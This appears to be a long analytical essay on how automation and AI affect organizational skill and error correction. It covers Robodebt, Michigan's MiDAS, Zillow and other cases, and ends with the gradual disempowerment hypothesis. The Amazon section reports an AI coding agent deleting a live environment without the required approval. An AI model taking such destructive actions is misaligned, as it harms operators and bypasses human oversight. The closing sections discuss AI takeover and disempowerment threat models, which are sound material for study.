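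Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers to lose this wisdom when they are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot how to settle a dispute between two employees may get sensible advice without learning what the dispute was about. Lindebaum and colleagues also describe the opposite process, in which managers use AI to challenge assumptions and have to fill the gaps in the AI's explanations. They expect this mainly where managers must justify their decisions to others. Researchers could test both predictions by varying deadlines and accountability, and then observing how managers handle a new problem without AI.

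Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, proposes a similar process for whole firms and distinguishes capability masking from capability erosion. Masking occurs when AI produces plausible work and managers wrongly conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. Erosion is the loss of skill that follows when they respond by hiring fewer people and training fewer juniors. For example, a software team might stop hiring beginners because AI keeps its output steady. Some years later, nobody may remember why the billing system treats one country's customers differently.

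The delay makes the hypothesis plausible but hard to check. If careers last thirty years and a firm's experts are evenly spread in age, a firm that stops training juniors today will lose only about a third of its experts in the first ten years. Its records could show no problem for most of that time.

Rohde calls the work a conceptual synthesis and doesn't claim to measure how common either process is. Some of the evidence is also dated. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good example of masking. A larger problem is that the masking argument holds only if the firm still depends on human skill, and if the AI has replaced that skill, the managers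 are right.

### Can AI capture tacit knowledge?

The strongest counterargument is that firms may be able to move their experts' knowledge into AI before the experts leave. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that interviews employees, drafts a write-up of what it has learned, critiques the draft and decides whom to ask next. In 864 simulations, the agent acquired complete knowledge of its subject 94.9% of the time. It could do so without speaking to the one specialist who had known everything at the start, by combining what colleagues had picked up.

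However, the employees were also language models. Their knowledge consisted of facts about a data table, such as what each column meant, which the researchers distributed through an imaginary company using a model of how diseases spread. Such facts are useful, and firms often fail to write them down, but they aren't tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because anyone who had a fact could state it when asked. Real employees may also be less forthcoming, especially if they expect the agent to take their jobs.

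People can't tell an interviewer what they can't put into words, but AI can also learn from examples. The polyp software is a better example of AI capturing tacit knowledge than the simulated interviews. Doctors can't fully explain how they recognize a flat growth among the folds of the bowel, but software can learn to recognize one from images. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect this figure is too high, because doctors in the trials may have been less attentive when working without the AI. Even so, the less experienced Norwegian doctors clearly did better with the software.

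Software that has learned a skill from experts can still go out of date. Laboratories examine the polyps that doctors remove, so the software's developers can keep collecting correct answers about those polyps even if doctors get worse at spotting them. They get no such answers about polyps that nobody saw. In other work, the "correct" answer is an expert's opinion, for example on whether a family needs help or whether a supplier is trustworthy. If the experts retire without successors, nobody can supply the developers with new answers when conditions change. A similar problem occurs in the version of March's simulation with tacit knowledge when people have no colleagues left to learn from.

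AI could also help people maintain their skills. A bank could use it to create practice valuations with planted faults for junior analysts to find, for far less than a partner's time would cost. These exercises would work like Bainbridge's simulator and share its weakness, which is that somebody has to think of the faults.

Losing some skills does little harm. Few offices need anyone who can add long columns of figures by hand, because calculators are reliable and a second one can check the first. Bainbridge recognized that some failures leave no useful job for a skilled operator. If a plant can shut down safely and cheaply, it should do so automatically, and if a failure develops within seconds, no person can respond in time. Keeping people in practice for such cases would waste money.

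### When lost skill leaves errors uncorrected

Skill loss reduces error correction only if the system fails and a person has to notice the failure or take over because no other system can. The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of failure, as colonoscopy shows. Suppose a group of hospitals performs 50,000 colonoscopies and its AI is out of order for 2% of them. If unaided detection has fallen by six points, as in Poland, doctors will miss adenomas in 60 more patients among those 1,000. If the AI raises detection by the trials' average of 8.1 points in the other 49,000, it will help find adenomas in nearly 4,000 more patients. Even a one-point gain would find them in 490 more. The skill loss would outweigh the gain only if the AI gave almost no benefit, which may be true for experienced doctors like those in Norway.

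A breakdown is easy to notice because the screen goes blank or the boxes disappear. But suppose a software update makes the AI miss flat growths but still mark others. The doctors get no warning, and they correct the error only if they spot growths that the AI hasn't marked. A loss of attention or skill would then affect every examination until somebody found the fault. The child-welfare staff who corrected faulty risk scores in Allegheny County were in a similar position, and they had learned their work before the county introduced the scores.

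Another system might still catch the faulty update. A program that tracked the share of examinations with a flat growth could raise an alarm within weeks, perhaps before any doctor became suspicious. A second AI could review the recordings, although it would help less if it tended to miss the same growths. Such backups work when somebody has already decided what to count. They are less likely to help with a fault like the one Anthony's analysts found at the bank, where nobody had thought to compare the software packages until people still learning the work used them side by side.

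## Cases in which automation replaced human judgment

Inquiries and lawsuits can trace an error from the first warning to the final correction, which few experiments or trials can do. The documents they make public show who raised the alarm, who heard it and how they responded. For each case, this section covers which human check the organization removed, what error followed, who noticed it first, how long the correction took and what forced it.

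### How Robodebt calculated debts

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government program called Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the program in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of each chapter.

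Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the two sets of records and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact payment details.

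Robodebt removed most of this work. The department's computers found the mismatches and sent letters telling people to explain them online. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming the benefit, then earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. The system averages the year's $13,000 in earnings to $500 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $300. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills the student $2,600 that they don't owe. Robodebt initially added a 10% penalty, which would make the bill $2,860.

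Averaging can also miss real debts. A person who earns $2,600 in a single fortnight, hides it and earns nothing else all year averages $100 a fortnight. The system finds no debt, although this person was overpaid by $500.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is especially error-prone for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

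From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

### The people who noticed

People noticed the problem before the program began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. That year, Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed.

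Many others raised the alarm over the next five years.

| Date | Source of the warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | Sent Cabinet a proposal that didn't mention averaging |
| Mid-2015 | A pilot in which about 60% of people didn't respond | Dropped a written briefing for the head of Human Services |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Kept the method |
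| December 2016 | Recipients, journalists and welfare groups | Defended the program and adjusted its procedures |
| March 2017 | A tribunal that ruled averaging unlawful | Neither appealed nor changed the general practice |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants from PwC | Never took delivery of their critical report |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Left its advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Stopped relying on averaging alone eight weeks later |

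The pilot result should have worried the department because the system averaged the income of people who didn't reply, so if most people stayed silent, most cases would depend on the least reliable method. Many of those who didn't reply had moved house or stopped checking their government accounts since leaving benefits, so the letters never reached them. By 27 January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

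Taylor knew from handling cases what information an officer needs to investigate a mismatch, and she saw that the new process didn't collect it. She told her supervisor, a staff help desk and more senior managers, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded.

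In this case, automation didn't stop people from noticing the error. Junior staff, lawyers and tribunal members all understood what was wrong, and several of them put it in writing, but the organization failed to correct it.

### Why the warnings didn't stop it

The government had already budgeted for Robodebt to save A$4.77 billion over eight financial years, and officials were under strong pressure to deliver the savings ministers wanted. The Royal Commission described a culture in which staff feared giving bad news to senior managers. Anyone who admitted that income averaging was unlawful would have left the budget short of the expected savings and, after the launch, would also have had to explain why the department had used it.

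The department had also made it harder for recipients to report errors. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told its officers to send people back to the website. This saved staff time, as intended, but officers' conversations with recipients had been one of the main ways the department learned that a mismatch had an innocent explanation.

The program's performance figures also hid the problem, because they didn't measure accuracy. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. The department reasonably rejected that description, since a letter asking for an explanation wasn't yet an accusation. But if the system calculated a false debt and the recipient didn't manage to disprove it, the case counted among the 80%.

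The tribunal corrected individual debts but not the rule behind them. When it set a debt aside, Human Services complied in that case and kept averaging everyone else's incomes. The first level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite them. In Argyris's terms, the department had single-loop learning at best, because it corrected the debts of people who challenged them but never asked whether it should calculate debts this way.

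The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Human Services paused the online system that month to improve it. Officials at Social Services gave the Ombudsman new legal advice in favour of averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed them, they handed over the earlier advice but falsely claimed that the program had since changed. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticized the program's administration but accepted that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

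*Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, March 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. The report cleared four other people. The investigation shows that even a second check by an independent office can be useless. The Ombudsman had good reasons to look for errors but depended on the departments for the evidence.

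Two recipients forced the correction by suing in the Federal Court. After the first sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second sued in June. While that case was under way, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without further evidence. The responsible minister learned of this advice five weeks later. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone, about five years after the first legal advice and almost three years after the errors had become front-page news.

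The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The robodebt program saved A$406 million but cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Two young men died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and their mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

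### How much of this did automation cause?

Robodebt allows a rough comparison because the department ran the program with different amounts of automation. In 2015, while programmers were building the website, staff ran a manual version with the same averaging rule, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply. In early 2017, the minister required a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. Over the next three financial years, the program still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts.

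Putting a person back into the process didn't fix the error, because that person was told to apply the same rule. A human reviewer can correct a bad rule only if they have permission to depart from it, or if someone with that permission listens to them.

Automation mattered more for the speed and scale of the harm. At 20,000 reviews a year, the old process would have taken about five years to reach the 99,404 people who had averaged debts by January 2017, and by then the online system had been fully open for only about four months. A slower program would have given the tribunal and the lawyers time to object before most of the letters went out. The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element at the outset was "a key factor in the harm it did".

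The remedies proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal mostly with people and institutions. Only two of its 57 recommendations come from its chapter on automated decisions. Others call for better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, a system for telling senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and publication of those rulings. The Australian Public Service Commission, which ran its own conduct inquiry, blamed a relatively small number of officials who lacked the "courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". That explanation may be too narrow, since so many separate checks failed, but it does place the fault with people.

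### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to manage unemployment benefits. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's designers built it to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. Employees had previously judged whether suspicious claims were fraudulent, but MiDAS could make that finding itself. Press accounts say the staff of the state's unemployment agency shrank by about a third around the same time.

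According to court records from the later lawsuits, when an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could treat that as evidence of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, much the same mistake as Robodebt's. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

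A state review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined, all made by computer without human involvement, were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016). In 2018, the journalist Robert Charette reported fuller figures in IEEE Spectrum. The state had judged 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings to be wrong, along with 44% of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings.

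The gap between 85% and 44% is the closest thing in these cases to a measured benefit of human review. The comparison is probably unfair, because the agency may have sent different kinds of claims to its staff. And 44% is terrible for any process that accuses people of fraud. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a similar impression, reporting that the agency had so far reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year.

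Claimants noticed the errors first, often when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages. They and their lawyers sued in April 2015, about 18 months after the system's launch. By the fall of 2015 the agency was promising that employees would double-check the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency still needed to explain more clearly why it had accused people. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022.

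The agency corrected its errors in stages. It stopped making fully automatic fraud findings after about 22 months, took roughly two more years to review the old ones, and compensated people only after seven years of litigation. Some of the agency's problems may have predated MiDAS. The Associated Press (2017) noted that an audit in early 2017 was at least the fifth since 2011 to criticize the agency.

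MiDAS later erred in the other direction. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, an audit found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and may have missed $840 million as a result. Auditors blamed faulty programming. In its response, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that its aging system and dependence on a vendor had affected its ability to make necessary changes. This is direct evidence that the agency had become less able to adapt. A manager can give fifty clerks a new instruction in an afternoon, but the agency needed an outside company to change its software, and Bridge Michigan expected replacing the system to take two years.

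### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell within a few months. Its program, Zillow Offers, relied on software to forecast each house's sale price. Its pricing specialists could adjust the forecasts.

In 2021 the company wanted to buy far more houses. That November, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the program, reported that managers had raised offers and restricted the pricing specialists' ability to question the software. Shareholders later alleged in a lawsuit that managers had also added to the software's prices to win more sellers. If so, some of the overpayment came from a business decision and had little to do with the forecasts.

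House prices had risen faster than expected in the first half of the year, so Zillow resold many houses for more than it had forecast. These forecasts were also wrong, but a company has less reason to investigate errors that make money. Then price growth slowed. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It told shareholders that it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by $304 million.

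A pricing system that is right on average can still lose money this way, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 2.5% on the houses it buys. A specialist who can reject doubtful prices may reduce this loss, for example by noticing a busy road that the data left out. The gain would depend on how often the specialist also rejected good deals, as in the field studies of overrides.

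Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying program, Zillow Offers, and dismiss about a quarter of its workforce. The program lost $881 million before tax that year. Rich Barton, then chief executive, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

Zillow corrected the error quickly. It identified the problem from its own resale prices within months and abandoned the business it had expected to be its future. Zillow bore the loss itself. Its main rival, Opendoor, also used software to set prices and stayed in the business. Opendoor did better in 2021 but lost $928 million in one quarter of 2022 after interest rates rose.

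### Two companies that brought people back

Toyota returned some manual work to its factories without waiting for a machine to fail. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that workers at one plant were hammering crankshafts into shape by hand, and that the company had set up about 100 workspaces for manual production across Japan. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran in charge, thought people needed to understand a process before they could improve the machines that performed it. Bloomberg credited lessons from this work with cutting waste in crankshaft production by 10% and shortening the production line by 96%.

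These figures came from the company and have no comparison group, so Toyota might have found the same improvements by hiring better engineers. But the example is useful because the manual work was what March calls exploration, not a way to catch the machines' mistakes. Machines still made most of the crankshafts. A benefits office could copy the idea by having a few caseworkers handle an ordinary sample of claims from start to finish and suggest changes to the software.

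In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer telephone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff and their union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer telephones. The bank later brought people back because it had misjudged the work.

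The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, about a month after the announcement, the bank apologized, said the jobs weren't redundant after all and offered the employees the choice to stay. The case resembles the reversals in the rehiring surveys, but here the reason is on record. Managers had misjudged how many people the bank still needed, though the public accounts don't establish that the bot gave wrong answers. The employees answering the calls were the first to see the mistake. If the bank had let them go before anyone challenged the estimate, it would have lost the people best able to show that the estimate was wrong.

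### An AI agent with too much access

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud-computing business in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent change a live system, and it deleted the environment in order to rebuild it. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but nobody approved this one.

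Amazon disputed much of this account. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and attributed it to user error because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. But it also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Both explanations can be right. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, though a person might have been more likely to hesitate before such a drastic repair. Requiring approval would have taken little effort and could have caught either kind of mistake. No public inquiry has examined the incident, so the evidence consists of anonymous accounts and statements from a company defending its own product.

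### What the cases have in common

Toyota had no comparable error to correct. The table covers the other five cases.

| Case | Human check removed | First to notice | Time to correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officers who contacted recipients and employers | Government lawyers | About 5 years | Federal Court cases |
| MiDAS | Staff who judged suspected fraud | Claimants | About 2 years to stop, longer to repair | Lawsuits and public criticism |
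| Zillow Offers | Some of the pricing specialists' discretion | The company, from its sales | Months | Its own losses |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 customer-service staff | Staff and their union | About a month | A workplace dispute |
| Amazon | A second person's approval | Not publicly established | 13 hours | The interruption itself |

The time to correction seems to depend more on who the error harmed than on how much the organization automated. Zillow was losing its own money, and engineers can easily see when a cloud service they run is interrupted. Robodebt's errors looked like savings in the government's accounts. In Michigan the penalties brought in money, and Congressman Sander Levin called for an audit of the state fund that received some of it. The people harmed by the errors in these two government programs were often poor and had few ways to make the agencies listen.

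With so few cases, this is only a suggestion. The slow corrections also happened in government and the fast ones in companies, so the difference could come from the law, politics or the lack of competitors. Wells Fargo is a counterexample. Between 2009 and 2016, the American bank's employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized, because managers had set them unrealistic sales targets. The Los Angeles Times exposed the practice in December 2013, and regulators fined the bank almost three years later. Robodebt lasted about as long after the press exposed it, although people made the decisions at Wells Fargo.

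One way to separate faults of automation from other faults is to ask whether conscientious employees with the same instructions would have made the same error. In the Robodebt case, employees did make the same error in 2015, and the main faults were an unlawful rule, a savings target and leaders who avoided the legal question. In Michigan, staff made fewer errors than the software but still far too many, which suggests that the procedure was bad and automation made it worse. Zillow's managers were pursuing growth, and Commonwealth Bank's managers miscounted the calls.

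This test probably understates the effect of automation, because employees don't always follow instructions. Some work slowly on a task they think is wrong, phone a claimant when the manual doesn't require it, or complain, as Taylor did. An agency that wanted to send 20,000 doubtful letters a week without software would have needed many more people like her, and at least some of them would have talked to a journalist or a lawyer. Software can make it practical to carry out a bad policy that reluctant employees would have slowed down.

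However, some of the human safeguards also failed because of how people acted. The lawyers in the two Australian departments had a duty to give independent advice. Information Age reports that the later conduct inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code 97 times between them. Anyone proposing to restore human judgment has to specify which people would exercise it and what would happen to them if they objected.

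### Why failures are a biased sample

Royal Commissions investigate benefits software only when it has gone wrong, so the cases in this section can't show how often automation leads to errors like these, or whether human offices produce fewer of them.

These cases are also a biased sample of how organizations correct errors. If 100 automated offices each discovered a serious error, and 95 fixed it within a month while five ignored it for years, inquiries would examine the five, and every report would describe warnings that managers ignored. Readers would conclude that automated organizations can't correct themselves, although 95% of them did. The Commonwealth Bank and Zillow cases partly offset this bias, but they became news because of job losses and the large sums involved.

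Hindsight also distorts the record of warnings. Inquiries look for people whose warnings were right and have less reason to collect the mistaken ones, although busy managers received both kinds and had to tell them apart. This excuse is weak for Robodebt, where the warnings came from lawyers and a tribunal and all made the same point, but it may be fair in other organizations.

A better study would choose its cases before anyone knew how they turned out. A government could list every automated decision system it introduces in a given year, along with similar offices where people still make the decisions. It would then record each serious error, the first warning about it and the date it was corrected. The body that the Royal Commission proposed to monitor and audit automated decisions could produce such records if it examined ordinary systems as well as suspicious ones.

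The error rates in Australia and Michigan are also poor estimates of how often a current AI system would be wrong, because they come from older systems. Robodebt followed fixed rules that only people could change, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A current AI system could read a student's payslips, see that the work stopped in July and ask the employer about it. It could also compare the proposed method with the Social Security Act and point out the conflict.

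The old cases are more informative about how organizations respond to warnings. Robodebt's managers already had advice that averaging income was inconsistent with the law, and they kept it from Cabinet. An AI that gave them the same advice might have changed little unless it could also send the advice to someone outside the department.

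## The link to gradual disempowerment

When an organization ignores its own mistakes, outsiders sometimes force it to correct them. Federal Court cases ended Robodebt, and a union got Commonwealth Bank to reverse its job cuts. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people could lose this kind of influence as AI takes over their work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, developed the concept of gradual disempowerment in contrast to the more familiar story in which an AI suddenly seizes control. In their account, no AI system has to plot against anyone. They reason about whole societies and don't test whether automated firms make more mistakes, so the link to error correction inside firms has to be inferred.

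### The argument, step by step

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests tolerably well, though they also produce wars and pollution.
2. People keep them that way partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence, because these systems need their labor and judgment. A government that lives on workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated.
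3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for much of this work, and organizations that use it outcompete those that don't.
4. As organizations need people less, the implicit influence fades. AI may also pursue an organization's targets more effectively, including targets that were always a poor match for what people want.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that needs few workers can still spend money on lobbying and media, and a change in culture can make voters readier to hand over more decisions.
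6. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues would count this permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

Even sympathetic readers dispute the argument's first step, which assumes that institutions serve people well enough for feedback to correct them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review that strongly supports the paper, calls existing institutions "rather terrible rather often" at giving people what they want, and says they succeed mainly because modern economies have so much surplus to waste. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if the first step overestimates institutions, the later steps and the proposed remedies need to be reconsidered.

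### Why organizations would keep replacing people

Step 3 depends on competitive pressure. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes how the first firms to adopt AI don't feel they are losing control. They do well, and their rivals copy them. Later in this account, a board may try to overrule its AI's strategy and see the share price fall because the AI's plan really was better.

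How quickly this squeezes out cautious firms depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two lenders start out equal. One automates every decision and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays for human reviewers and grows by 8%. After 30 years, the cautious lender has about 37% of their combined business. If they grow by 20% and 10% instead, its share is about 7%. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, criticizes it for never being concrete about how strong the pressure would be. The pressure could also favor firms with human reviewers, if the reviewers prevent enough expensive mistakes.

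A second mechanism, anticipatory disinvestment, can start before AI can do the work. People and organizations stop investing in human skills because they expect those skills to lose their value. Suppose training a loan officer costs a lender $60,000 and makes the officer worth an extra $12,000 a year. Over ten years the training brings in $120,000. If the lender expects AI to take over the job in four years, the training brings in only $48,000, so the lender stops offering it now. If the AI then turns out to be late or mediocre, the lender may have to use it anyway for lack of trained officers.

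The studies of skill covered people who lost practice, or never got any, once the software was in use. Here the loss comes from a forecast, which may be wrong. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also summarizes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that extends the chain. In Sahoo's version, institutions delegate more to AI because people are less efficient, human abilities decline, and resistance becomes harder and harder.

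### Where error correction comes in

Employees notice mistakes, as the payments manager did with odd invoices. The organization also depends on them, which gives their objections some weight. A loan officer who thinks a fee is unfair can argue with the manager, work slowly, resign or talk to a regulator. A lender that replaces its loan officers with AI loses people who can notice mistakes and put pressure on it to correct them.

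These two losses support different claims that are easy to confuse. One is that an organization becomes worse at detecting departures from its own goals. The other is that it becomes better at detecting them, but its goals are moving away from what people want or were never very close to it. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ.

A lender makes 10,000 loans of $1,000 each. With human loan officers, 10% of borrowers default and repay nothing. The lender replaces the officers with AI, and then one of two things happens.

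In the first version, the tax office changes a form and the AI misreads applicants' incomes. It approves people who can't repay, and defaults rise to 14%. An experienced officer might have spotted the new form in the first week.

In the second version, the AI works perfectly. It finds 400 borrowers who are about to default and offers each an extra month for a $150 fee. Each borrower accepts eight times, paying $1,200 in fees before repaying the original $1,000. Some fall behind on rent to do it. The practice is legal in this example, and defaults fall to 6%.

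| | Misread incomes | Extension fees |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 14%, up from 10% | 6%, down from 10% |
| Effect on the lender | Loses $400,000 | Gains $880,000 |
| Rival lenders | Gain an advantage | Have a reason to copy it |
| Who has a reason to stop it | The lender's owners | Borrowers and regulators |

A lender that keeps misreading incomes will lose money until it finds the cause or closes, so competition partly limits the first kind of failure. A public agency with no competitors has less protection. Competition rewards the second kind of failure, which appears in the lender's own figures as record profits. Better error detection would make it worse, because the AI would get better at finding borrowers who can just about afford another fee.

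Human loan officers might have objected. Suppose the lender had 20 of them, each with a one-in-ten chance per year of objecting. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 88%. It would be 19% with two people left to supervise the AI, and zero with nobody left. But an objection might not change what the lender does. If replacing an officer who resigns costs $30,000, losing all 20 would cost the lender $600,000, less than the $880,000 it gains from the fees and the repaid loans together. The implicit influence in step 2 may therefore already be weak in some firms, and an officer who tells a regulator may achieve more than one who quits. Staff also sometimes take part instead of objecting, as at Wells Fargo, where they opened the unauthorized accounts.

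*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots, links its subject to the paper in a way that fits the second claim. If teams of people and AI outcompete purely human teams but produce work that reflects human values less well, more and more of the important work will go to the mixed teams, even if nobody misses an error.

### Two conceptual studies of organizations

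Two conceptual works about companies describe what might be lost when AI replaces human staff. They give reasons to expect a loss but don't measure one.

*Organizations As Digital Enactment Systems* (2023), by Ioanna Constantiou, Marta Stelmaszak and Mayur Joshi, starts from an older theory that treats organizations as systems for interpreting their environment. In that theory, people scan for information, decide what it means and learn from the result. The researchers expect that if digital technology replaced people in all three activities, the organization would stop interpreting its environment and start creating one out of its own data. They call this digital enactment.

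Lending is a plausible example. If a lender's software refuses loans to everyone in one district, nobody there builds a record of repaying the lender. The missing records make the district look risky, so the software refuses the next applicants too. The lender's data stay consistent with its decisions even if the district has changed completely.

In *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, Logothetis's summary of the study for the university, Joshi says that replacing people with AI may limit or prevent them from "noticing environmental shifts" and acting on them. The summary also says that the replacement could make scanning and interpretation more efficient and precise. So the theory allows for an organization that measures its surroundings more exactly but understands them less. It doesn't establish that machines are worse at this than people, who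 also see what they expect to see. The lender could break its feedback loop by having the software approve a few random applicants from the district. In Sturm's simulations, machine learning helped most when conditions changed fast, which also counts against the idea that machines are worse.

*The looming AI risk* (2026), an essay by Faisal Hoque, Pranay Sanklecha and Paul Scade in the business school IMD's magazine, is closer to the example of the lender's missing loan officers. It argues that middle managers form an ethical layer in a company. They see what a policy does to customers and employees, and they have a duty to take responsibility for the decisions they carry out, to recognize cases the policy's writers didn't expect, and to speak up. If a manager reports a harm, the company can at least respond to it.

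Hoque and colleagues' main example weakens the case for relying on people. In 2023, ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims, which its doctors then denied in batches. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, and one of them denied more than 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at that speed. Cigna had kept qualified physicians as its ethical layer, but they did almost nothing to check the algorithm. Hoque and colleagues conclude that managers need time to think and real authority to override the system.

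They also make two claims about algorithms. The first, that software can't weigh the considerations in a hard case, is empirical and looks less secure as AI improves. The second is that people shouldn't delegate ethical choices to something nobody can hold accountable. This second claim isn't refuted by more capable AI, but it doesn't imply that the people who keep the job will choose well.

### Would people resist?

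In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. The scenarios contain plenty of positive feedback, where each change makes the next more likely, but almost no negative feedback, where a change provokes a reaction that slows it. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues treat society as passive. They mention revolt only briefly and assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it.

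Jedlička expects conflict instead. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. The European Union has stronger labor protections than the United States or China, so it might follow a different path. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI become strong enough to change how companies and governments develop or use it, possibly before such AI exists.

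Defenders reply that resistance works because those in charge need the people who resist. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that people without formal power can still refuse to work, and that those in charge know that, for now, they need the work done. The Commonwealth Bank dispute fits both sides' arguments, since the union won, but while the bank still needed people to answer the telephones. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of Belarus, where large protests against a disputed election didn't make the rulers back down.

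Some defenders compare people's future position to that of the British king. The tax office still collects money in his name, but he can't spend it. The comparison is awkward for them because Parliament fought a civil war and executed a king in the course of establishing that arrangement.

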